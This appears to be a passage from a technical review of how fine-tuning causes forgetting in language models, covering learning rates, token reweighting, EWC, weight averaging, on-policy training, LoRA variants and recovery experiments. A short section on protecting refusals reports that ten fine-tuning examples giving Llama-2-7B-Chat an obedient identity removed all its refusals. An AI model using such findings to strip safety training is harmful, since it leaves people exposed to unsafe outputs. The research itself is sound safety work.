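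A lower learning rate does not always reduce the loss of general capabilities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one epoch of reasoning training lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and to 40.5% at 10⁻⁵. The model also learned less competition mathematics at the lower rate. A second epoch closed most of the mathematics gap but left IFEval at 41.6%, so undertraining does not fully explain the lower IFEval score.

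Lowering the learning rate may simply weaken a persona. Mukherjee and colleagues found that adjusting learning rate, weight decay and training length reduced the spread of a behavior to new subjects mainly by weakening it in the subject they had trained it on. A developer who lowers the rate should therefore check how strongly the model shows the trained behavior.

### Why smaller steps might help

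Lin and colleagues model a training step as a blend of two probability distributions, the model's current distribution q and the new data's distribution p. The step produces a distribution proportional to q^(1−λ) × p^λ, where λ is the step size. Each step can raise the loss on old data by at most aλ + cλ², for some constants a and c.

Suppose training takes T equal steps that add up to a total Λ. The limit on forgetting is then

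aΛ + cΛ²/T.

Reaching a given target takes roughly the same total Λ however the steps are divided, so the first term stays about the same. The second term halves when training uses twice as many steps of half the size. Written in terms of the required improvement on the new data, Δ, the result is

forgetting ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ.

This is an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that a particular run with smaller steps will forget less. Its first term remains however small the learning rate is, so the limit always allows some forgetting.

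The constants grow with the size of the updates that improbable tokens cause. The theory therefore predicts that higher learning rates are safe for data with fewer such tokens, and that the safe rate is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of improbable tokens per example. On ESCI, models trained only on the final label did about as well at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ as at 10⁻⁶, but models also trained on written reasoning needed the lower rate. By the same argument, training a persona with unusual vocabulary should need a lower learning rate than training a mild change of tone.

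### Token-adaptive reweighting

Lin and colleagues' own method, Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), reduces the influence of improbable tokens. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the probability p that the model currently gives to each token in the training responses, and the loss −log p.
2. Set a temperature τ to the median of the responses' average losses in the batch.
3. Give each token the weight p^(1/τ), or 0.01 if that is larger.
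4. Multiply each token's loss by its weight, average the results and update the model, treating the weights as constants.

With τ = 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81. A token with probability 0.05 would get 0.0025, but the floor raises this to 0.01. Its loss of 3.0 contributes 0.03, less than the 0.085 from the more probable token. The method recomputes the weights at every step, so a low-probability token's weight rises as the model assigns it a higher probability.

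The table shows average scores, in percent, for the three models on MedCalc and the general tests. FLOW is an earlier method that gives more weight to easy examples. Weight averaging is a simple form of model merging.

| Method | MedCalc, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 penalty | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
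| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Weight averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

No method removed the trade-off between MedCalc accuracy and general capability. At the higher learning rate, TALR preserved 12 points more general capability than ordinary SFT but scored 1.7 points lower on MedCalc. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate came within a point of TALR's MedCalc score and preserved 19 points more general capability than TALR. TALR is therefore most useful when a developer cannot reach the target at a low learning rate.

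The LoRA runs used the same learning rates as full fine-tuning, far below what LoRA usually needs, and learned little, so the LoRA row is not a fair test of the method. Gemma also distorts that row's general average. It scored 12.4% at both rates, which looks more like a failure to produce valid answers than gradual forgetting. Lin and colleagues took the settings for the older methods from previous work, so each row shows one point on a method's learning-forgetting curve rather than the best the method can do.

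TALR could be a poor fit for training personas. It gives less weight to improbable tokens, and the words that mark a sea captain's voice are ones an ordinary assistant is unlikely to produce. The method would therefore limit how well the model learns the persona as well as how much general capability it loses. Lin and colleagues tested it only on domain-specific fine-tuning.

### Penalties on weight movement

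Another way to restrain training is to charge the model for moving its weights. Weight decay, which did not reduce forgetting in Biderman and colleagues' code experiments, pulls weights toward zero. An L2 penalty toward the starting weights pulls them back to where they began:

L = L_new + λ Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every weight costs the same to move. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), given in this form in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026), charges more for the weights that old tasks depend on:

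L = L_new + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Fᵢ, the Fisher information, is usually estimated as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of old data with respect to weight i. It is large when a small change to the weight would noticeably alter the model's predictions. EWC approximates the curvature term in the earlier expansion of the loss, but it treats each weight separately, so it misses damage from several weights changing together. It must also store an importance value for every protected weight. *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?* (2025) proposes a related penalty whose importance estimates take a twentieth of the time and 10% to 15% of the storage of earlier methods.

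In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026), EWC protected general skills well. In a Spanish run with importance estimated from the Tülu instruction data, EWC matched the translation quality of ordinary SFT and averaged 65.1 on general benchmarks, compared with 55.8 for SFT. However, it did not preserve the model's ability to follow instructions about the translation itself, such as how formal it should be. Estimating importance from data with such instructions hardly improved this ability, which scored 34.8 compared with 32.3 for SFT, and it lowered the general average to 58.1.

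According to the paper, translation training puts little pressure on the weights that general benchmarks depend on, but constant pressure on the weights that control how the model translates. If persona training divides skills in the same way, EWC could protect coding, which persona dialogues seldom exercise, but not the ability to follow a length limit in conversation, which uses the same weights as the persona.

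The gains were smaller when the training taught new facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured how well a model kept facts it already knew while learning others. With EWC, the model learned 94.8% of the new facts and scored 82.6% on the old ones. A stronger penalty raised the score on old facts to 86.9% but cut the share of new facts learned to 44.4%. Weight decay, L2, EWC and LoRA improved retention by at most about 5 points over ordinary SFT, while self-distillation, which trains a model toward its own predictions, improved it by about 13.

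LoRA users can also apply EWC. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) reports an average gain of 8.92 points over plain LoRA, but that figure comes from image datasets.

### Averaging the original and tuned weights

A developer can also reduce an update after training, by interpolating between the original weights θ₀ and the tuned weights θ₁:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

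Setting α to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. For LoRA, changing α is the same as scaling the adapter, so by the earlier quadratic estimate, half the update would cause about a quarter of the forgetting. Averaging is worthwhile if more than a quarter of the behavior remains.

How much of a behavior survives merging is hard to predict. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) merged models that answer directly with models that reason at length. Accuracy and answer length changed slowly at low merging weights and then shifted sharply. A persona that followed this pattern might be almost absent at a merging weight of α = 0.3 and nearly complete at 0.7. Some merged models were also more accurate than the reasoning model while writing less.

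*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that averaging preserved skills after reinforcement learning from human feedback better than a wide range of other methods, and recommended different mixing ratios for different parts of the model. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found that combining a pretrained language model with its fine-tuned version preserves general knowledge.

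In Lin and colleagues' table, though, averaging at the higher learning rate did worse on both measures than ordinary SFT at the lower one (40.1% and 64.4%, against 53.4% and 69.2%). Thede and colleagues also found that TIES merging improved general capability but reduced domain performance. Averaging is easy to try on a finished model because it needs no retraining, but a developer who can still choose the learning rate should try a lower one first.

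### RL's Razor

All of these methods limit how far a model moves from its original state. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that it matters more which solution the model learns, because a task usually has many good solutions and some are much closer to the original model than others. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, none of which is a narrow behavior. They trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, rewarding only correct answers and using no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models' average score on six general tests barely changed, while the SFT models' average fell, most steeply when the training task was mathematics.

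KL divergence on the new task's prompts predicted this forgetting, though less closely than in the toy experiment, where it explained 96% of the variation. In that experiment, a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. Weight change was a much poorer predictor there, explaining only 58% of the variation even when weighted by Fisher information, as in EWC.

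Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model because it reinforces answers the model already gives. Suppose the model writes correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers, in their original proportions, gives 75% A and 25% B. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. If an SFT dataset always uses B, fitting it raises the KL divergence to −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If the dataset always uses a correct answer that the model would write 0.1% of the time, the KL divergence is 6.9.

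Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution that has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The proof uses KL measured from the new model to the old, as in the example. Their best predictor of forgetting was KL measured from the old model to the new, although both directions predicted forgetting well in the toy experiment.

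Two further experiments separated the effect of the training data from that of the algorithm. On the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The protection therefore came from training on the model's own output, not from penalizing wrong answers. In the toy experiment, SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

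### Objections to the KL explanation

Joshi and colleagues dispute that SFT causes forgetting because the model did not generate its own training data. They reproduced a case from *Retaining by Doing* in which Llama-3.1-8B forgot badly after SFT on MMLU questions. With other settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues mainly compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, another on-policy method. The teacher is a copy of the model that has the example answer in its prompt. The student writes its own answer without the example, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's. When settings were chosen by the sum of learning and retention, SFT gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. The two methods also did about equally well on tool use. On bar exam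 questions, however, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. On-policy training was also less sensitive to the learning rate. It therefore still has an advantage, but a smaller one than comparisons with badly tuned SFT suggest.

KL divergence may also be the wrong quantity to track. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning that kept more of its earlier skill than one trained with SFT, even though its KL divergence was larger. The paper suggests that SFT changed the model's outputs less but reorganized its internal circuits more.

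If a large KL divergence causes forgetting, penalizing it during SFT should help, but the results are mixed. A weak penalty nearly halved forgetting in Riemer and colleagues' chat models. Lin and colleagues saw almost no effect, possibly because their coefficient of 0.001 was too small. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), a KL penalty cut Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's MedCalc score from 57.4% to 35.6% and raised its HumanEval score only from 1.2% to 10.4%. Lowering the learning rate instead gave 54.4% on MedCalc and 66.5% on HumanEval.

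### Training data in the model's own style

The work on KL still suggests having the model write its own examples for behavioral training. A developer could prompt it to speak as a sea captain, collect the answers, and then train it on them without the prompt. The answers would keep the model's usual facts, structure and way of laying out arithmetic, so training would have less to change besides the voice.

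*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers one reason this might work. SFT data contain many tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions, and the model's own output contains few. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. The choice of teacher matters for a similar reason. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations written by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, though the two students also differed in their earlier training.

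Refusal training is the closest behavioral test. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instructs a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests, filters its responses with a safety classifier, and trains the model on those that pass. Safety improved substantially in Qwen3 and DeepSeek models and reasoning stayed competitive, but the experiments used only LoRA and single-turn prompts.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three sources of responses for safety training, using full fine-tuning and matched data: an external teacher, a fixed set of the model's own responses, and responses the model wrote during training. Responses written during training gave the best balance of safety and reasoning, with the largest gains in small models (8.85 points in one with 1.5 billion parameters). A fixed set becomes outdated as the model changes,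 so generating the data once may capture only part of the benefit.

A model also cannot learn from self-written data what it is unable to write. In the experiments on explicit distributional control, a model trained on its own responses scored 68.9% on HumanEval but only 21.6% on MedCalc, compared with 54.4% on MedCalc when training used a low learning rate. This limitation should matter less for a persona that the model can already play when prompted.

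There is less evidence for personas. *Open Character Training* (2025) trains LoRA adapters partly on a model's reflections about its own character and its conversations with itself. The method strengthened the intended traits, but it combines several kinds of data, so it does not isolate the effect of who wrote them. A direct test would train one copy of a model on its own captain dialogues and another on captain dialogues from a stronger model, then compare the copies' other skills once raters judged the two captain personas equally strong.

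Even then, the model's own dialogues would not be fully on-policy. The model wrote "Aye" because it was prompted to be a captain, and the word is still improbable without that prompt. Self-written data can remove incidental differences in style, but the model still has to learn the captain's voice.

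## LoRA variants built to protect existing knowledge

Plain LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, and several variants also restrict which directions those are. By the output-change formula, an update of a given size does less damage if old inputs have only small components along the input directions it responds to. The variants differ in how they look for such directions and in whether they restrict the update to them throughout training or only at the start.

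### Starting from the weakest directions

The simplest variants use only the model's weights to set the starting adapter. PiSSA takes the singular value decomposition of the original matrix and builds the adapter from the r components, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with the largest singular values. *MiLoRA* (2024) proposes using the r components with the smallest. In the formulas He and colleagues give for both, the starting adapter B₀A₀ is the sum of the chosen components, with √σᵢ going into each factor. Training freezes the remainder, W₀ − B₀A₀, so the model's outputs are unchanged at the first step.

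PiSSA is designed to learn faster than plain LoRA. Plain LoRA starts with B at zero, so A receives no gradient at first and the adapter changes slowly. PiSSA avoids this by starting both factors from large values. MiLoRA freezes the strong parts of the weight matrix, which should protect existing knowledge if most of it is stored there.

MiLoRA's protection has two gaps. First, it sets only the initial values of A and B, and training can then move them toward any direction. Second, old inputs may have large components along the directions where the weights have small singular values. The original layer mostly filters these components out, but if they are large, a modest update along those directions would change old outputs a lot.

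Switching off the adapter restores the original model in plain LoRA, but in both of these methods it leaves W₀ − B₀A₀. A developer therefore has to save B₀A₀ and add it back to recover the original model.

### Using activations from the data to be preserved

CorDA and LoRA-Null also need a sample of text that draws on the knowledge to be kept, such as factual questions.

CorDA records each layer's inputs on a sample of data and multiplies W₀ by their second-moment matrix Σ before decomposing it. A part of W₀Σ is weak if the layer barely responds to the corresponding input direction or if the sampled inputs contain little of that direction. CorDA then multiplies the parts by Σ⁻¹, so that they sum to W₀ again, and trains the r weakest. He and colleagues also describe a mode that favors learning the new task, which uses that task's data and trains the strongest parts.

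Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Null*, choose the directions from the activations alone. The construction works on one weight matrix at a time:

1. Run the model on 256 questions from NQ Open, a set of factual questions, and store the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X.
2. Decompose X. Its output-side singular vectors are directions in the layer's input space, and each singular value shows how heavily the questions use that direction.
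3. Keep the r directions with the smallest singular values, as the columns of N. The product NᵀX is then close to zero, so these directions approximate the null space, where it would be exactly zero.
4. Compute W₀NNᵀ, the part of the original matrix that responds to those directions, and factor it into the starting B and A.
5. Freeze W₀ − BA and train the adapter.

The first version of LoRA-Null trains both A and B, so A can drift out of the null space. The second version freezes A and trains only B. Since AX is close to zero, BAX stays close to zero whatever B becomes.

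A two-dimensional example shows why old outputs stay fixed. Suppose W₀ = diag(3, 1) and the old inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 2). The layer turns (1, 1) into (3, 1). The old inputs have no component along (1, −1), so A = (1, −1), and the matching part of W₀ gives B a starting value of (1.5, −0.5). The frozen remainder has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), which still turns (1, 1) into (3, 1).

Suppose training changes B to (4, 2). For the old input, A gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the adapter adds nothing and the output is still (3, 1). For a new input, (3, 1), A gives 2, and the output changes from (9, 1) to (14, 6). The layer has learned something about the new input without changing its output for the old one.

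The protection weakens when these conditions hold only approximately. If A drifts to (1.1, −1), the output for (1, 1) becomes (3.4, 1.2). Even with A frozen, an old input missing from the sample, such as (1.1, 0.9), has a small component along (1, −1), so its output shifts by 0.5 in each coordinate. A sample of factual questions may therefore do little to protect the model's French or tool calling, whose activations could lie along directions the sample doesn't cover.

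Tang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics, a domain rather than a behavior, with the same training settings for every method. They used TriviaQA and NQ Open to measure how much factual knowledge the model retained. All scores are percentages.

| Method | GSM8K | TriviaQA | NQ Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | – | 52.5 | 18.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.6 | 46.6 | 3.2 |
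| LoRA | 43.0 | 46.0 | 1.2 |
| PiSSA | 51.7 | 43.7 | 2.3 |
| MiLoRA | 41.5 | 47.0 | 3.7 |
| CorDA | 41.5 | 49.0 | 7.2 |
| LoRA with a random, frozen A | 35.9 | 45.5 | 3.4 |
| LoRA-Null, both factors trained | 44.4 | 50.0 | 8.0 |
| LoRA-Null, A frozen | 45.0 | 51.2 | 9.7 |

LoRA-Null with a frozen A matrix learned slightly more mathematics than plain LoRA and kept five more points on TriviaQA. A control with a random frozen A trained as many weights but did worse than LoRA-Null on all three tests, so the choice of directions mattered, not just the freezing.

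LoRA-Null still lost about half of the model's original NQ Open score, although the sample used to choose its directions came from that dataset. The sample's activations may not have been close enough to zero, even in the directions where they were smallest, to prevent training from changing the model's answers. The tests also require an exact match with the expected answer, so a model that retains a fact can be marked wrong if it words its answer like the mathematics solutions it was trained on.

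The advantage was smaller on a newer model. After Tang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on code, MiLoRA scored 47.0% on HumanEval and 62.2% on TriviaQA, compared with 47.2% and 61.6% for LoRA-Null with A frozen. Plain LoRA scored 45.3% and 60.2%.

### Constraints that last through training

Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, protect the k strongest directions of the original matrix and enforce the protection at every step. Let the columns of Uₖ and Vₖ be the k strongest output and input directions. The update is

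ΔW = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) BA (I − VₖVₖᵀ).

The right-hand factor removes the input's components along the protected input directions, and the left-hand factor removes the update's output along the protected output directions. For a protected input vᵢ, the right-hand factor gives zero, so (W₀ + ΔW)vᵢ = W₀vᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. The same holds for the transpose, so each protected pair of directions keeps its strength σᵢ exactly. Projecting only on the output side would not be enough, because the update could still map vᵢ to other output directions.

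This guarantee applies to the weights, and outputs for old inputs can still change. In the two-dimensional example, OPLoRA with k = 1 protects the first axis because W₀ is strongest there. The update must have the form diag(0, c), which changes the output for the old input (1, 1) from (3, 1) to (3, 1 + c). OPLoRA also does not limit the size of the update, so an intruder dimension could still form among the unprotected directions.

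Xiong and Xie trained Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on common sense, mathematics and code. The table compares plain LoRA with OPLoRA at k = 128. The target score is the average of eight tests for common sense, the GSM8K score for mathematics, and the score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, for code. Retained capability is the average score on three tests from outside the training domain, which differ between domains. All scores are percentages.

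| Model and training data | LoRA: target | LoRA: retained | OPLoRA: target | OPLoRA: retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, common sense | 66.9 | 30.8 | 67.7 | 31.3 |
| Llama-2, mathematics | 44.9 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama-2, code | 37.6 | 56.1 | 39.2 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5, common sense | 68.4 | 49.5 | 68.6 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, mathematics | 82.2 | 61.0 | 83.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5, code | 80.2 | 60.3 | 80.4 | 60.7 |

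OPLoRA did better in all six rows, but its advantage in retained capability was under a point in five of them. The tables omit the original models' scores, so it is unclear how much forgetting there was to prevent. The extra projections lengthened one training run from 5 hours 13 minutes to 6 hours 12 minutes.

O-LoRA uses a penalty instead of a projection, and it protects something else. It is a method for learning tasks in sequence, with a new adapter for each task while the earlier ones stay frozen. When training adapter t, it adds

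λ Σᵢ ‖AᵢAₜᵀ‖²

to the loss, where the sum runs over the earlier adapters. Each entry of AᵢAₜᵀ is the dot product of an old adapter's input direction with a new one's, so the penalty keeps the new adapter's input directions roughly orthogonal to those of earlier adapters. A developer who trains a warm tone first and refusals second might preserve the tone this way. But the penalty contains no term for the original model's skills, and for the first adapter it is zero.

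Some other variants use orthogonality for reasons unrelated to forgetting. He and colleagues describe a penalty in AdaLoRA that keeps an adapter's own directions orthogonal to one another, which makes it easier to rank them by importance and drop the least useful.

### Protecting refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests. SaLoRA and SafeLoRA aim to prevent this. SaLoRA tries to keep the model's activations on harmful requests unchanged, much as LoRA-Null does for factual questions.

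SafeLoRA is applied after training and needs no data. For each weight matrix, it subtracts the base model's weights from those of the aligned chat model and treats the directions of the difference as a "safety subspace". It projects the LoRA update onto this subspace and, if the projection is too dissimilar to the original update, uses the projection instead. OPLoRA does the opposite, keeping updates out of the directions it considers important. SafeLoRA's projection alone could not stop an update that exactly reversed the alignment training, because that update would also lie in the safety subspace.

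Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the original tests of SaLoRA and SafeLoRA cannot be compared because the two used different layers, ranks, learning rates, training lengths, harmful questions and graders. Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead choose checkpoints by accuracy on the new task, as a developer would. They tested SafeLoRA, but not SaLoRA, on four small chat models, varying the rank, the adapted layers and the number of epochs but not the learning rate.

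The table shows some of their results for the most accurate checkpoint of each method. Science means science questions with written reasoning. Harmful is how often Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, marked answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts as unsafe. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful | SafeLoRA: accuracy | SafeLoRA: harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
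| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 68.5 | 6.9 | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 76.8 | 7.0 | 81.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1 | 3.6 | 69.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7 | 5.7 | 75.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 86.9 | 48.7 | 85.9 | 5.8 |

SafeLoRA helped on arithmetic, but on the science questions both 8B models became less accurate and gave more harmful answers. For Llama, choosing the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint instead would reduce harmful answers to 3.3%, slightly below plain LoRA, but would also lower accuracy to 67.7%.

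The largest apparent gain, on ARC, is probably misleading. ARC training teaches a model to reply with a single letter, and the Qwen model then answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. SafeLoRA reduced the incoherence, so much of the 43-point improvement may reflect more coherent answers rather than more refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring coherence alongside safety.

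The choice of safety questions can also reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model more harmful. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one benchmark and more on another. Harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell, so a protective method may appear more necessary when tested after one epoch than after five.

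### How much of the gain survives fair tuning

Tang et al. and Xiong and Xie each used a single learning rate for all methods on a given task. This can favor one method over another, because a variant that starts from larger values takes larger effective steps.

He and colleagues tested 20 variants by training Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and code at rank 8, using eight learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. On GSM8K, the best score from any variant was 75.59%, compared with 75.51% for plain LoRA. The test included PiSSA but not MiLoRA, CorDA, LoRA-Null or OPLoRA. With each method at its best learning rate, PiSSA scored 72.9% and plain LoRA 75.5%. At 10⁻⁵, PiSSA scored 69.1% and plain LoRA 64.4%, so a study that tested only that rate would have reported a gain of almost five points.

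*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern for Gemma-3-1B trained on mathematics at rank 128, in a comparison that also included MiLoRA. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Rate 2 × 10⁻³ | Best score | Best rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | 9.1 | 17.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| MiLoRA | 11.3 | 19.6 | 13.7 | 20.0 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
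| PiSSA | 13.7 | 20.7 | 9.6 | 20.7 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The three best scores differ by less than a point, which is about how much scores vary between repeated runs of one method. Tuning therefore removes most of the variants' advantage in learning the new task.

Neither study measured forgetting, so we don't know how tuning affects retained capability. In Tang and colleagues' mathematics runs, plain LoRA scored nearly nine points below PiSSA, which suggests the shared learning rate was too low for plain LoRA. A higher rate would probably have improved its mathematics but also increased forgetting, so tuning alone might not close the five-point gap on TriviaQA. LoRA-Null therefore has the best case for a real advantage, though the size of that advantage is uncertain.

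Xiong and Xie's comparisons with other variants are harder to interpret. PiSSA scored 28% on HellaSwag, close to the 25% expected from guessing, after common-sense training that should have improved its score. On Qwen, MiLoRA scored 2.6% on MBPP after the same training, compared with 58.6% for plain LoRA. The shared learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ may have been too high for these two variants. A fair test would plot each method's learning-forgetting curve over a range of learning rates.

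### Persona and tone data

None of these studies trained a protective variant on persona or tone data. The closest experiments used general instruction data. Tang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B this way and rated its conversation on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions scored out of ten. Plain LoRA scored 5.41 on MT-Bench and 60.3% on TriviaQA. LoRA-Null with both factors trained scored about the same on MT-Bench (5.38) and higher on TriviaQA (64.3%). Freezing A at the same rank gave a similar TriviaQA score (64.5%) but lowered the MT-Bench score to 4.82.

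After Llama-2-7B was trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated assistant responses, its TriviaQA accuracy was 49.9% using LoRA-Null with its A matrix frozen and 23.5% using plain LoRA. However, this comparison doesn't measure how much either model had learned.

The lower conversation score may reflect a problem that matters more for personas. The null-space method works best when new inputs differ from old ones, but a persona has to change the answers to familiar questions. If the preserved sample includes ordinary arithmetic questions, an adapter confined to their null space can barely change the responses to them, so the sea captain would answer in the assistant's usual voice. Describing the captain in the prompt might supply activations that the adapter can act on. OPLoRA doesn't face this form of the conflict because it takes its protected directions from the weights rather than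 a sample of questions.

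## Recovery experiments: whether a skill is erased or suppressed

When a model scores lower on arithmetic after persona training, the skill may be erased, so that the weights no longer support it, or only suppressed, so that the weights still support it but the model doesn't use it when asked. The benchmark score looks the same either way. The difference matters to a developer because a few examples may restore a suppressed skill, while the model has to relearn an erased one.

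*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023) introduced the view that fine-tuning shifts which task a model infers from its prompt. On this view, a model trained on sea captain dialogues might treat an arithmetic question as an invitation to chat. A different prompt could then bring the skill back. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 paper for evidence that this can happen.

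To test whether a skill is suppressed rather than erased, researchers change the prompt, retrain the model briefly or edit its weights. If changing the prompt restores the skill, that is strong evidence of suppression, because the weights stay the same. For example, Harmon and colleagues' coding models seemed to forget much less when the prompt included worked examples. Failing to restore the skill this way is only weak evidence of erasure, since a different prompt might have worked.

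### Retraining that cannot teach the answers

Recovery after brief retraining is good evidence of suppression only if the retraining could not have taught the skill from scratch. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, met this condition by using invented facts. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

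Zheng and colleagues checked whether the model still stored the old facts by retraining it on questions about half of the original people and testing it on the other half. One fictional person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so retraining could only improve accuracy on the other half by restoring access to facts the model already had. Accuracy on that half returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model after those 150 steps, and to 96% when they retrained it at the end of the new training.

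Zheng and colleagues also tested a behavior, the refusal of harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request on a safety test, but refused none after they trained it on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model then raised the refusal rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of suppression, because ten refusals might also be enough to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it. Training a model without safety training on the same ten refusals would show whether they are.

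### Reasoning that returned after twenty updates

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, studied a case in which changing the prompt failed and retraining worked. The starting model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, solved 94.7% of 221 competition mathematics problems. Sheikh used LoRA at rank 32 to train three copies on the model's own correct solutions to other problems, a form of domain training. The "drilled" copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the "once-trained" copy on 4,480 solutions once each. The third copy was trained on the same problems as the drilled copy, just as often, but with a new solution each time.

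Each copy then had further training that did not teach mathematics. The mildest version was one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions. Two stress tests used three times the learning rate for only 20 updates, one on instructions and one on puzzles answered without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of competition problems solved.

| Copy | Before further training | One pass of instructions | Stress test, instructions | Stress test, bare answers |
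| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| New solution each time | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Repeating the same texts made the reasoning fragile, but the scores before further training did not show this. Across four sets of drilled problems, the drilled copy lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained copy in the instruction stress test.

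For all these scores, Sheikh changed the prompt to open the reasoning block for the model. Without this change, no copy reasoned in a block after the instruction stress test, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. Opening the block restored every copy except the drilled one, which often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself. Sheikh then added the word "Wait" whenever the drilled copy stopped too soon. This recovered 41% of its extra loss after the instruction stress test and 6.5% after the bare answers. By a criterion set in advance, this counted as lost competence.

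Retraining overturned this reading. Sheikh measured recovery after k updates as

R = (a_k − a₀)/(a_ref − a₀),

where a₀ is the damaged copy's accuracy, a_k is its accuracy after retraining and a_ref is the once-trained copy's accuracy after the same stress test. Five updates on 160 solutions to new problems raised accuracy from 59.3% to 93.9% in one damaged copy and from 22.5% to 92.8% in the other.

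Those solutions might have retaught some mathematics, so Sheikh also tried examples that showed little more than the format of reasoning. These were 640 responses the base model wrote to chat prompts, each with a complete reasoning block followed by an answer. Only about 1% to 1.5% of the prompt collection were worked mathematics problems. After 20 updates, the two copies solved 94.0% and 92.3% of the competition problems. Recovery was (94.0 − 59.3)/(94.7 − 59.3), or 0.98, in the first copy and 0.97 in the second. Sheikh had registered a recovery of 0.5 as the threshold for dropping the claim that competence was lost, and therefore withdrew the claim.

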